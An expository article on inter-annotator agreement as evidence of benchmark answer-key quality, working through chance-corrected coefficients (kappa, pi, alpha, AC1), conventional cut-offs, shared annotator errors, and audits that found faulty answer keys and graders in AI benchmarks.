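# Inter-annotator agreement as evidence of benchmark quality, and what replaces it when no human annotators are involved

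## Benchmarks, answer keys and what has to be shown about them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring responses, that researchers use to compare models. The scores depend on an answer key, which is the stored set of correct answers or labels. When people wrote the key, the benchmark's developers usually defend it by reporting inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same question the same label. If a program generated both the questions and the answers, there are no annotators to compare, so the developers need other evidence that the key is right.

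The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, notes that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. It adds that benchmarks vary considerably in quality, and that shortcomings in benchmarking practice make their validity hard to judge.

The individual questions or tasks in a benchmark are its items. An item includes whatever the model receives to work on, such as a passage of text or a folder of files. A grader, usually code but sometimes a language model or a person, decides whether a response counts as correct. Some sources use other terms. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls an item a "test item" and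 uses "evaluation" for what others often call a benchmark. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, calls an item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial".

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each word problem, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is the same as the one in the key. Exact match was by far the most common scoring method, used for at least some items in 81.3% of the benchmarks, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

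Items for AI agents (models that act through software tools) have more parts. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list four: the written instruction, the environment the agent works in, a reference solution (a stored solution that should be correct) and the grading script. They had language models cross-check these parts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instruction specified one data file, but the reference solution read a different one. Neither part looks wrong by itself. The benchmark's creators and nine subject-matter experts had reviewed the tasks in several rounds, yet the audit found 12 defects, all of which the creators confirmed.

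### Four claims behind a score

Suppose that a model scores 80% on a benchmark. Anyone who reads the figure as a measure of ability accepts four claims:

- The answer key is right.
- The grader accepts right responses and rejects wrong ones.
- Solving the items requires the ability that the developers intended to test.
- Other people can repeat the whole procedure and get the same result.

Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for the others. Published benchmarks have failed on each of the first three, and one of those benchmarks shows that the fourth guarantees little.

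A single missing step can introduce errors into an answer key. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to cases. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, a program computes the tax owed for the answer key. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, the result is 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the entry should be zero. The program carried the −1,090 forward and arrived at a refund of $387, whereas the form gives a tax of $703. A model that followed the form would therefore be marked wrong. When Xiao and Cai restored the missing step and changed nothing else, 27 of the 300 stored answers changed.

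A right answer also has to follow from what the model can see. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions broke a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records in its data that have identical inputs but conflicting labels. No model that gives the same answer to the same input can match all of those labels. Some labels may be wrong, or the summaries shown to the model may omit the detail that justified them.

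A right answer also doesn't prove that the program behind it is sound. In a tax case from another benchmark, DeonticBench, the reference program counted a dependent father twice and omitted the taxpayer's own exemption. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the total of $4,000 was correct.

Graders can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes 96 cases where the model must state an amount of tax. Its scorer deletes decimal points before parsing the number, so $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713. The correct answer in the key is $259,487, and the scorer allows an error of about 10%, but it rejects the response because the altered figure is a hundred times too large. Xiao and Cai repaired the scorer and regraded the same responses from three models. Acceptance rose by more than 80 percentage points for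 each model, with no change to the key. They found the opposite fault in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. One task requires the agent to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote test replies with the right totals but the wrong budget decision, and the grader gave them full marks.

An item may also be solvable without the ability it is meant to test. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, includes some requests that an agent should recognise as impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a trivial agent that returned only empty responses, and so could not look anything up or interpret a ticket rule, passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.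 The paper defines "task validity" as the condition that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability, and "outcome validity" as the condition that a positive grade indicates success. Construct validity is the wider question of whether a benchmark's scores support claims about an ability.

The claim about repetition covers the items and the answer key as well as the models' responses. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers freeze the test environment at release and avoid external websites that change. For the responses, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. Even so, a model's output can vary at temperature zero, which should remove random choice, because of details such as how a provider batches requests.

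Getting the same result again is weak evidence for the other claims. OpenExempt, a benchmark about which assets a bankrupt person can keep, lists $4,450 as the most that one legal provision can protect of a car worth $8,200. But its final answer treats the full $8,200 as protected under the same provision. The two figures cannot both be right, though Xiao and Cai do not decide which is legally correct. Conflicts of this kind affect 33 of the 100 records in that part of the benchmark. Rerunning the code that produced the lower figures still reproduces them exactly.

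### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of a process: repeating it yields the same results. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the meaning that people attach to a label or score. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes whether a measurement can be repeated (reliability) from whether it is correct (validity).

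A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but wrong. Repeated weighings on it, or on a second scale with the same defect, will not reveal the error, but weighing an object of known weight will.

A little algebra shows why consistency cannot reveal an error of this sort. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, writes an observed value X as the sum of a true value T and an error E:

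X = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed values that comes from variance in the true ones, or Var(T) / Var(X). Suppose the true weights in a group of people have a variance of 100, and a jumpy scale adds random errors, unrelated to weight, with a variance of 25. The observed variance is then 125 and the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. If a scale instead always adds two kilograms, the error E is 2 for everybody and its variance is zero. The reliability is then 100/100, or 1, even though every reading is wrong, because reliability reflects only the part of the error that varies.

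Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may agree with one another while misinterpreting a concept in the same way or applying the same flawed assumption, and they call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity. Agreement between people who worked separately is still informative, because careless or confused people would often have differed. A deterministic program, however, returns the same answer each time it runs on the same input, whether or not its logic is sound, so its consistency is almost no evidence that its answers are correct.

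### Where answer keys come from

An answer key can come from human annotators, from a program or from a language model.

Human annotators read each item and supply a label, a judgement or a written answer. Often there is no independent record of the truth to check their work against. Harvey and colleagues observe that if the true value were available for every item, annotation would be unnecessary. Teams therefore use substitutes for the true value. A "gold label" is often an expert's answer that the team treats as the truth. A "silver label" combines several people's answers, for instance by majority vote.

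A program computes the answer from material it has generated or read in, following a rule that people can inspect. Because the rule is the same for every item, the program avoids the slips a tired annotator makes, but one mistake in the code can damage every item that reaches the faulty line, as the missing zero did in RuleArena Tax.

A language model can write fluent questions and answers on almost any subject. It resembles a human annotator more than a conventional program, because its answers may change from one run to the next and do not follow an explicit rule that anyone could check.

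Many benchmarks mix their sources. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 33.6% of benchmarks took their items from a single source. Of all the benchmarks reviewed, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% used data generated by language models. These figures cover only the items, and the answer key may have a different origin. RuleArena Tax, for example, combines written tax instructions with answers from a program. Grading can also be mixed. According to Tu and colleagues, the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench uses language-model judges, exact string matching and checks on numerical ranges. For such a benchmark, a single agreement figure could cover at most the parts that people labelled.

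In a programmatically generated benchmark, code produces the items and their answers without a person labelling each one. People still choose the kind of problem, write the sentence templates and decide what counts as a correct answer, but they make those decisions once for the whole benchmark.

### A benchmark made by a program

Problems about networks suit this method well. A network, or graph, consists of points called nodes joined by links called edges; in a directed graph, each edge runs one way only. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark built with a random graph generator that controls the number of nodes and the edge density. *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes directed graphs in sentences such as "Node 0 is directed to nodes 1, 3" and asks whether a path exists between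 two nodes. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists the edges as arrows and asks for a true-or-false answer. *GraphNIAH* (2026) uses real citations between scientific papers and asks whether a chain of them, in either direction, connects two papers. Its answer key depends only on the citations in the text given to the model, so two papers count as unconnected if that text contains no chain between them, even if the full citation database does.

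In a small example benchmark of the same family, code called the generator draws a random directed graph and picks two nodes, A and B. A rendering step turns the graph into English: "A can send messages to C. C can send messages to D. D can send messages to B. B can send messages to E. Can a message travel from A to B?" An answer program runs a graph search on the graph itself. It starts at A and marks every node that A can reach directly, here only C. From C it marks D, and from D it marks B, so it stores "yes". If it had run out of new nodes before reaching B, it would have stored "no". The grader compares the model's response with the stored word. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so the generator can reproduce the same graphs. No person labels the items, and the code can produce ten thousand of them as easily as ten.

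For this benchmark, the four claims are as follows. The answer in the key must be "yes" exactly when the English sentences allow a route from A to B. The grader must accept a correct answer in any form the instructions permit. Doing well must require a model to follow the links in the right direction. Another researcher who runs the generator with the same seed must get the same questions and answers.

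## The case for agreement between annotators, and its statistics

Anyone can check an answer in the network benchmark by tracing the route through the sentences. Many benchmarks have labels that can't be checked so directly, such as whether a remark is offensive or whether one sentence contradicts another, so developers rely on inter-annotator agreement.

### From agreement to correctness

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a handbook chapter on labelling language data, lays out the reasoning behind this practice. It has four steps:

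1. The guidelines are meant to define a correct label for each item, but the annotators create the labels, so there is no reference copy to check them against.
2. Researchers can still check whether the labelling process is reproducible, by having several people label the same items.
3. If those people agree, the process is reproducible.
4. A process has to be reproducible for its labels to be correct, but a reproducible process can still produce wrong labels.

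The test needs several people because one person who labelled the items twice might remember the earlier answers. It usually covers only a sample of the items. Once the sample shows that the process is reliable, a single annotator can label the rest. The agreement figure is therefore evidence about the labelling procedure, and most of the labels in the finished answer key may come from only one annotator.

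Reproducibility is necessary because disagreement limits how accurate labels can be. If two annotators give different labels to an item that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they label 100 such items and agree on 70, at least 30 of their 200 labels are wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. However, agreement puts no lower limit on accuracy, because two annotators can agree on every item and be wrong every time.

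Researchers can estimate accuracy from agreement only if they assume something about the annotators' mistakes. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and each annotator is independently right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For annotators who are right 90% of the time, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Observed agreement of 82% therefore implies 90% accuracy if the annotators do better than guessing and their mistakes are independent, which they aren't if both annotators learned the same wrong rule.

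### Four conditions

Whether agreement shows even reproducibility depends on how the researchers ran the test. Artstein requires that the annotators follow written guidelines, work independently and come from a well-defined population, and that the sample represent all the material.

Without written guidelines, annotators may agree because of knowledge that they cannot pass on. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of experts who have worked together for years. They may choose the same labels because they know the purpose of the research, and a new team with the same instructions could not repeat their results. Researchers also cause a problem if they add rules during labelling, because the early and late labels then follow different instructions.

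Annotators' labels are not independent if they discuss difficult items or settle them by a vote before anyone measures agreement. The agreement figure then partly reflects the discussion. A shared starting point can also undermine independence. In a doctoral dissertation, Beck gave annotators pre-filled labels described as the work of an AI system. They were less likely to correct a label when they had to supply the right value as well as report the error. Two annotators who start from the same suggested labels could therefore agree on many of the same errors without discussing them.

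The population that annotators are drawn from matters because they bring their own assumptions to the task. Three linguistics students from one department, for example, might share a theory of grammar that isn't in the guidelines. If the researchers don't say how they chose their annotators, others can't recruit a comparable group or tell how far the agreement would extend to other people.

An unrepresentative sample can leave the hardest distinctions untested. According to Artstein and Poesio, Klaus Krippendorff, a leading expert on the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences, recommends a sample in which each label is common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Rare labels therefore require large samples. If a label applies to a tenth of the items, two people who assigned it at random at that rate would both choose it for one item in a hundred, so the sample needs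 500 items. For a label that applies to one item in a hundred, the sample needs 50,000.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance, and the amount depends on the task. Two people who choose at random between two equally likely labels will agree on half of the items on average, and with three such labels they will agree on a third.

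Chance agreement also depends on how evenly the labels are distributed. In an example that Artstein and Poesio take from earlier work, 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "statement" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the utterances and both say "request" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% without reading any of them. An observed agreement of 90% on such data is slightly worse than chance.

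The standard correction compares the agreement that annotators achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved. Let Ao be the observed agreement and Ae the agreement expected by chance. The annotators exceeded chance by Ao − Ae. Perfect agreement would have exceeded it by 1 − Ae. The corrected coefficient is the ratio of the two:

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and negative when the annotators agree less often than chance would predict. For the dialogues, it is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

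Artstein shows how much the correction can matter with a task in which annotators search scientific text for passages about the renaming of genes. The text has just over 19,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and only about 200 of them belong to such passages. Suppose two annotators each mark 200 tokens and have none in common. They completely disagree on what a gene renaming is, yet both left the same 18,600 tokens unmarked, so their observed agreement is 18,600 / 19,000, or 97.9%.

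Each annotator marked about 1.05% of the tokens and left 98.95% unmarked. The agreement expected by chance is 0.0105² + 0.9895², or about 0.9792, slightly higher than the observed 0.9789, so the corrected coefficient is about −0.01. If 100 of each annotator's 200 marked tokens had matched, observed agreement would have risen by only one percentage point, to 98.9%, but the coefficient would have risen to 0.49. With a label this rare, the coefficient depends almost entirely on whether the annotators mark the same tokens.

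### Kappa, pi and alpha

The common coefficients all use this correction, but they estimate chance in different ways. Artstein and Poesio compare several of them on a small data set in which two annotators label 100 utterances as statements or requests. The annotators agree on "statement" for 20 utterances and on "request" for 50, so observed agreement is 0.7. Annotator A uses "statement" 30 times in all, and annotator B uses it 40 times.

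| Coefficient | How it estimates chance | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Every label is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Scott's pi (the same as Fleiss's kappa for two annotators) | Both annotators use the labels at the pooled rate: 35% and 65% | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator keeps their own rate: 30% and 70% for A, 40% and 60% for B | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.348 |
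| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rate, with a correction for small samples | 0.543 | 0.344 |

A researcher can raise S by adding labels that nobody will ever use, because each extra label lowers the agreement expected by chance. The other coefficients avoid this weakness by estimating chance agreement from the labels that the annotators chose.

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to any number of annotators. It measures agreement on an item as the fraction of annotator pairs that chose the same label. If two of three annotators say "statement" and the third says "request", one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement is 1/3. The coefficient averages this figure over all items and estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels. Fleiss called his measure kappa even though its model of chance is Scott's, and researchers have confused it with Cohen's kappa ever since. Artstein advises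 authors who report a "kappa" to say which one they mean.

Alpha also pools the labels. Its small-sample correction works like drawing two labels from a bag without putting the first one back. In the example, the bag holds 200 labels: 70 say "statement" and 130 say "request". The chance of drawing two matching labels is (70 × 69 + 130 × 129) / (200 × 199), or 0.543, slightly below the 0.545 that Scott's method gives. The gap shrinks as the number of labels grows. When all disagreements count equally, alpha and pi have an exact relationship, where N is the total number of labels:

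1 − alpha = (1 − pi) × (N − 1) / N

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing an agreement measure, states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every item with unordered categories. This is wrong, as an extreme case shows. Suppose annotator A answers "yes" to all 100 items, while annotator B answers "yes" to 50 and "no" to 50, so they agree on half of the items. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own answer rates to calculate the agreement expected by chance. That is also half of the items, so kappa is 0. Scott's pi pools the answers into 75% "yes" and 25% "no", which gives an expected agreement of 0.625 and a pi of −0.33. Alpha is also −0.33.

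Which model of chance is better depends on what the agreement figure is for. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for testing whether a labelling process is reproducible. Other people may label the rest of the data, so a systematic difference between two annotators is a sign that the process gives different results with different people. Cohen's kappa treats part of that difference as chance and so does not penalize it.

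They do see a use for Cohen's version. An investor might consult two analysts, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". Their advice is hard to reproduce because they will often disagree. But when they do agree on a share, the investor has more reason to trust the advice than if two like-minded analysts had agreed. In practice the coefficients seldom differ much, and the difference shrinks as the number of annotators increases.

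### When some disagreements are worse than others

Pi and both kappas in their basic forms count every disagreement as equally serious. That suits unordered labels, but it makes little sense for a five-point scale, where ratings of 4 and 5 are much closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Alpha can take the difference into account because it measures disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as:

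alpha = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. A distance function measures how serious each kind of disagreement is. For unordered labels, the distance between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical ratings, researchers can use the square of the difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 are at distance 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 are at distance 16. Do is the average distance between labels for the same item, and De is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool.

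Artstein and Poesio give an example with three labels: statements, requests for information, and checks, in which a speaker asks the listener to confirm something the speaker already believes. Two annotators agree on 88 of 100 utterances. In six of the other cases, one says "request" and the other "statement"; in the remaining six, one says "request" and the other "check". If all disagreements count equally, the observed disagreement, Do, is 0.12 and alpha is about 0.80. Artstein and Poesio then treat a check as halfway between a statement and a request, at a distance of 0.5 from each. Six disagreements now count fully and six count half, so Do falls to 0.09. The disagreement expected by chance, De, also falls, to 0.488, and alpha becomes 1 − 0.09 / 0.488, or about 0.82.

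Both results come from the same labels. A researcher who reports alpha should therefore say which distance function they used and why, and readers can't safely compare two values computed with different functions. Another practical advantage of alpha is that it can handle missing labels, whereas Fleiss's kappa, as James notes, needs the same number of labels for every item.

### The 0.8 and 0.67 conventions

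None of these formulas determines how much agreement is enough. The usual cut-offs come from content analysis, where Krippendorff's 1980 textbook suggested treating values of alpha above 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as grounds for tentative conclusions only. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, brought the approach into computational linguistics, arguing that the various percentages researchers had been using to defend their labels were uninterpretable because they ignored chance. Researchers adopted the cut-offs along with the coefficient, though not always exactly. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, an early study of phrases such as "the house", credits the cut-offs to Carletta but puts the lower one at 0.68.

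Krippendorff was cautious about the lower figure from the start, and Artstein and Poesio recount that he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a much more generous scale, published by J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch in 1977, which labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A dataset with a coefficient of 0.65 therefore has "substantial" agreement on their scale, even though Krippendorff would consider it too unreliable for even tentative conclusions.

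Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, object that all such boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. They advise researchers to set a target before labelling starts, based on a pilot study or on earlier work with a similar task. Artstein and Poesio are somewhat more favourable to 0.8, but they call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". In their three-label example, Scott's pi is 0.7995 and Cohen's kappa is 0.8013, so the same annotations fall just short of 0.8 on one measure and just pass it on the other. They admit that it took a lot of experimenting to find numbers that fell on either side of the threshold.

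Showing that a coefficient is significantly above zero only rules out random labelling, and a benchmark needs far more than that. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how far the figure might move with a different sample. Klie and colleagues estimate that researchers who expect a coefficient of about 0.8 need at least 500 items with labels from several annotators to know it to within 0.05 either way with 95% confidence.

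### What researchers report

Klie and colleagues also examined how researchers use these measures, collecting 591 papers that introduced text datasets, nearly all from before 2023. People had labelled or written the data in 298 of them, and 52% of those papers reported some measure of agreement. One of the three authors did all the coding and rechecked it several times, so there is no agreement figure for the study's own coding.

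In 52% of cases, the paper gave the agreement value without interpreting it. Another 27% used a loose description such as "high" or "fair", and some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Values of alpha were rarely above 0.8, and most were below 0.67. No paper gave a confidence interval. Of 288 reported values, 91 came from a subset of the data, and the median subset had 200 items, fewer than the recommended 500. The sample favoured popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues suspect that practice elsewhere was worse.

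*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent survey that covers more kinds of human judgement. It used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main venues for natural language processing. By its count, about 40% of the tasks came with a named measure of agreement. The share rose from 34% in 2018–2021 to 42% in 2022–2025, and Krippendorff's alpha became the most common choice.

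The older figure of 52%, from Klie and colleagues, is a share of papers that introduced datasets, while the newer 40% is a share of individual tasks, including tasks with a single annotator, where agreement is impossible to measure. The two figures therefore don't show a decline. A paper can also name an agreement measure without reporting its value. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list agreement values among the details that papers still underreport, but their published counts can't be used to work out what share report them.

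The extraction was itself a labelling task, so the researchers labelled 72 tasks by hand to measure agreement. Averaged over all the details they recorded, alpha was 0.585 between people and 0.606 between the model and the final human labels, both below the 0.67 cut-off. For the question of which agreement measure a paper used, alpha was higher, at 0.815 between people and 0.735 between the model and the final labels. The 40% figure is therefore more reliable than the overall averages suggest.

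Reporting also varies with the purpose of the labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues separate tasks that create a resource, such as a dataset or benchmark, from tasks in which people judge model output. They test whether a paper mentions at least one of four forms of quality control: a measure of agreement, annotator training, a procedure for settling disagreements, or filtering of poor labels. They do not publish an agreement rate for each purpose. Papers were most likely to mention a form of quality control when the task created a resource and least likely when people judged model output. Human grades for model responses therefore tend to come with less evidence of quality than human-written answer keys, even though a benchmark score can depend on either.

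Readers often can't check the conditions behind an agreement figure either. In the same survey, 90% of tasks had some information about where the annotators came from, but only 34% had guidelines complete enough for someone else to repeat the work, and only 19% had any mention of training. Without the guidelines, an outsider cannot tell whether the annotators agreed because of the instructions or because of something else they had in common.

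Many answer keys also combine several people's labels, most often by majority vote. The usual coefficients measure agreement between individual annotators, so they can understate how stable the combined labels are. James points to a separate measure, k-rater reliability, which estimates how closely one group's combined labels would match another's. It too measures only consistency, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the annotators share.

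## When annotator agreement is misleading or cannot be had

### When annotators make the same mistakes

Suppose the guidelines for a set of yes-or-no items are wrong about a tenth of the items, so anyone who follows them mislabels those items. Two annotators each follow the guidelines 95% of the time and depart from them independently, so they agree on 90.5% of the items. If all their mistakes were independent, that agreement rate would imply that each annotator was 95% accurate. Their actual accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%.

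Shared mistakes can also distort the scores of models. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) studied this with simulations in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, because with real data nobody has the true labels. They created 3,000 artificial items, each with a single feature and one of five true labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator. They then trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, scoring it first against the corrupted labels, as a real benchmark would, and then against the true ones. They varied how strongly the feature predicted the label and how many mistakes the annotators made, which gave values of kappa from 0 to 1.

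Random mistakes did little harm because they had no pattern for the network to learn. The network's measured accuracy was lower than its true accuracy, since some of its correct answers were marked wrong where the key was mistaken. But when the annotators overused the least common label, the network learned to overuse it too, and mistakes that matched the annotators' were counted as correct. This made its measured accuracy too high at lower values of kappa. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, the inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55. For moderate and strong relationships, measured accuracy was inflated at kappa values that researchers commonly tolerate, and for weak ones it could be inflated even at values above 0.8.

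Such habits are plausible. In a transcript, "Yeah" can express agreement or merely show that someone is listening, and an annotator may routinely choose one. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. A link would reveal a pattern, but finding none would not rule one out. The test also misses any mistake that both annotators make, since the item then counts as an agreement.

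Artstein objects that the simulated mistakes were synthetic, so the experiments show only that, in theory, agreement may not predict successful learning. There is little evidence about the mistakes real annotators share, but two small studies provide some. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators labelled how 15 citations from one source misrepresent the cited paper, with a kappa of 0.763. An expert then confirmed 83.3% of the labels they had agreed on. In a set this small, that must be 5 of 6 or 10 of 12, so the expert rejected one or two. The expert confirmed all the agreed labels from a second source. The paper concludes that agreed labels are almost always correct, but so few items cannot establish this.

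In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one annotator checked whether images matched their benchmark labels, including 30 control images whose labels the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. The annotator rejected none of the correct control labels. Of the 14 wrong ones on which they gave a definite answer, they accepted 4 (29%) and rejected 10 (71%). Annotators who share this tendency to accept the label they are shown will agree on many of the same errors. Researchers can use controls to detect the tendency and adjust for it. If this annotator rejected 10% of a benchmark's labels, the corrected estimate of wrong labels would be 0.10 / 0.71, or about 14%.

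### When annotators agree by luck

Annotators can also agree by making the same guess. Kappa corrects for this across a dataset, but the labels they guessed remain in the answer key. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) estimates how many there are, assuming that annotators always agree on easy items and, in effect, guess at random on hard ones.

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, use two labels equally often and agree on 900 items, for a kappa of 0.8. In this model, the 100 disagreements are all hard items. Because two coin flips match half of the time, about 100 more hard items are probably among the 900 agreements. That is 11% of the agreed labels, with an upper limit of 13.8% at 95% confidence. The early study of phrases such as "the house" had 121 disagreements in 992 items, which gives an upper limit of 15%.

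Under this model, kappa also equals the share of easy items, provided that labels have the same distribution among easy and hard items. Let *e* be that share and *q* the probability that two annotators match on a hard item. Expected agreement is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. Subtracting the chance level *q* and dividing by 1 − *q* leaves *e*. A kappa of 0.8 therefore means that about a fifth of the items are hard.

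Adding annotators removes many of the lucky guesses, because five coins all match only once in 16 throws. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, which is below the usual cut-offs, but at most 5% of the unanimous labels are guesses, again with 95% confidence. Two annotators could meet that standard only if they disagreed on at most 33 items, a kappa of 0.93. So a dataset with a lower kappa can have cleaner agreed labels.

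These guesses matter when researchers compare models. If annotators agreed on 900 items and 125 of those labels are guesses, two models that are equally good on the easy items could differ by up to 35 correct answers (3.9 percentage points) through luck alone. That is more than the gap between many competing models. A guess may still be right, so the share of guesses is not an error rate. The annotation model also assumes that annotators never make the same mistake on an easy item, so its estimate excludes shared misreadings.

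### When one label dominates

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared translated versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, with benchmarks originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. To find which original questions depend on local knowledge, they had three professional annotators per language label 100 questions as "culturally sensitive" or "culturally agnostic". Although these labels describe the questions rather than give their correct answers, they show how two agreement measures can give opposite impressions of the same data.

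| | Danish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that a majority called sensitive | 97% | 59% |
| Questions on which all three annotators agreed | 84% | 83% |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as Fleiss's kappa does, but estimates it differently. In the Danish data, 277 of the 300 labels were "sensitive", or 92.3%. All three annotators agreed on 84 questions, and on each of the other 16, one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so observed agreement was (84 + 16/3) / 100, or 0.893. Under Fleiss's kappa, chance agreement is 0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858. That leaves little room for improvement on chance, and kappa is (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.25.

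AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on some items, and guess less when one label is very common. For two labels, its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.923 × 0.077 = 0.142, which is 1 minus the estimate used in Fleiss's kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.893 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142), or 0.88. In the Swedish data, the labels are more evenly split, so both estimates of chance agreement are close to a half and the two coefficients are almost equal.

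Which of the two Danish coefficients is more useful depends on what a reader wants to conclude. The published counts imply that 18 of the questions were called agnostic by at least one annotator, but only two by all three. The labels are therefore good evidence that nearly all the Danish questions need local knowledge, but poor evidence about which ones don't. Readers need the full counts to see both points, because either coefficient alone shows only one.

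In the extreme case, every label is the same. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested services that resell access to language models and looked for harmful content added to the responses. Two authors reviewed 64 responses that automatic screens had flagged, and both judged all 64 to be harmless. Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0 divided by 0, and Wu and colleagues report it as undefined. They also point out that the reviewers' shared rules for judging the responses could still contain errors. The reviewers' agreement doesn't show whether they would have recognized harmful content, because neither identified any.

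### When one figure covers different kinds of items

A high overall coefficient can hide a group of items on which annotators barely agree. Artstein describes a study in which annotators rated a computer character's replies from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent). The character gave an on-topic answer when it was confident that it had understood the question, and otherwise evaded the question with an off-topic reply. For two of the annotators, the results were as follows:

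| Replies | Number | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic | 232 | 0.936 |
| Off-topic | 242 | 0.137 |
| All | 474 | 0.859 |

The overall figure passes the 0.8 cut-off even though the annotators agreed little better than chance on the off-topic replies, which make up about half of the data. Both annotators gave most on-topic replies the top rating and most off-topic replies low ones, and this large, obvious difference between the groups raises the overall figure. Artstein compares this to two people estimating the weights of elephants and mice. They may be unable to tell a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one, and still agree almost perfectly across all the animals.

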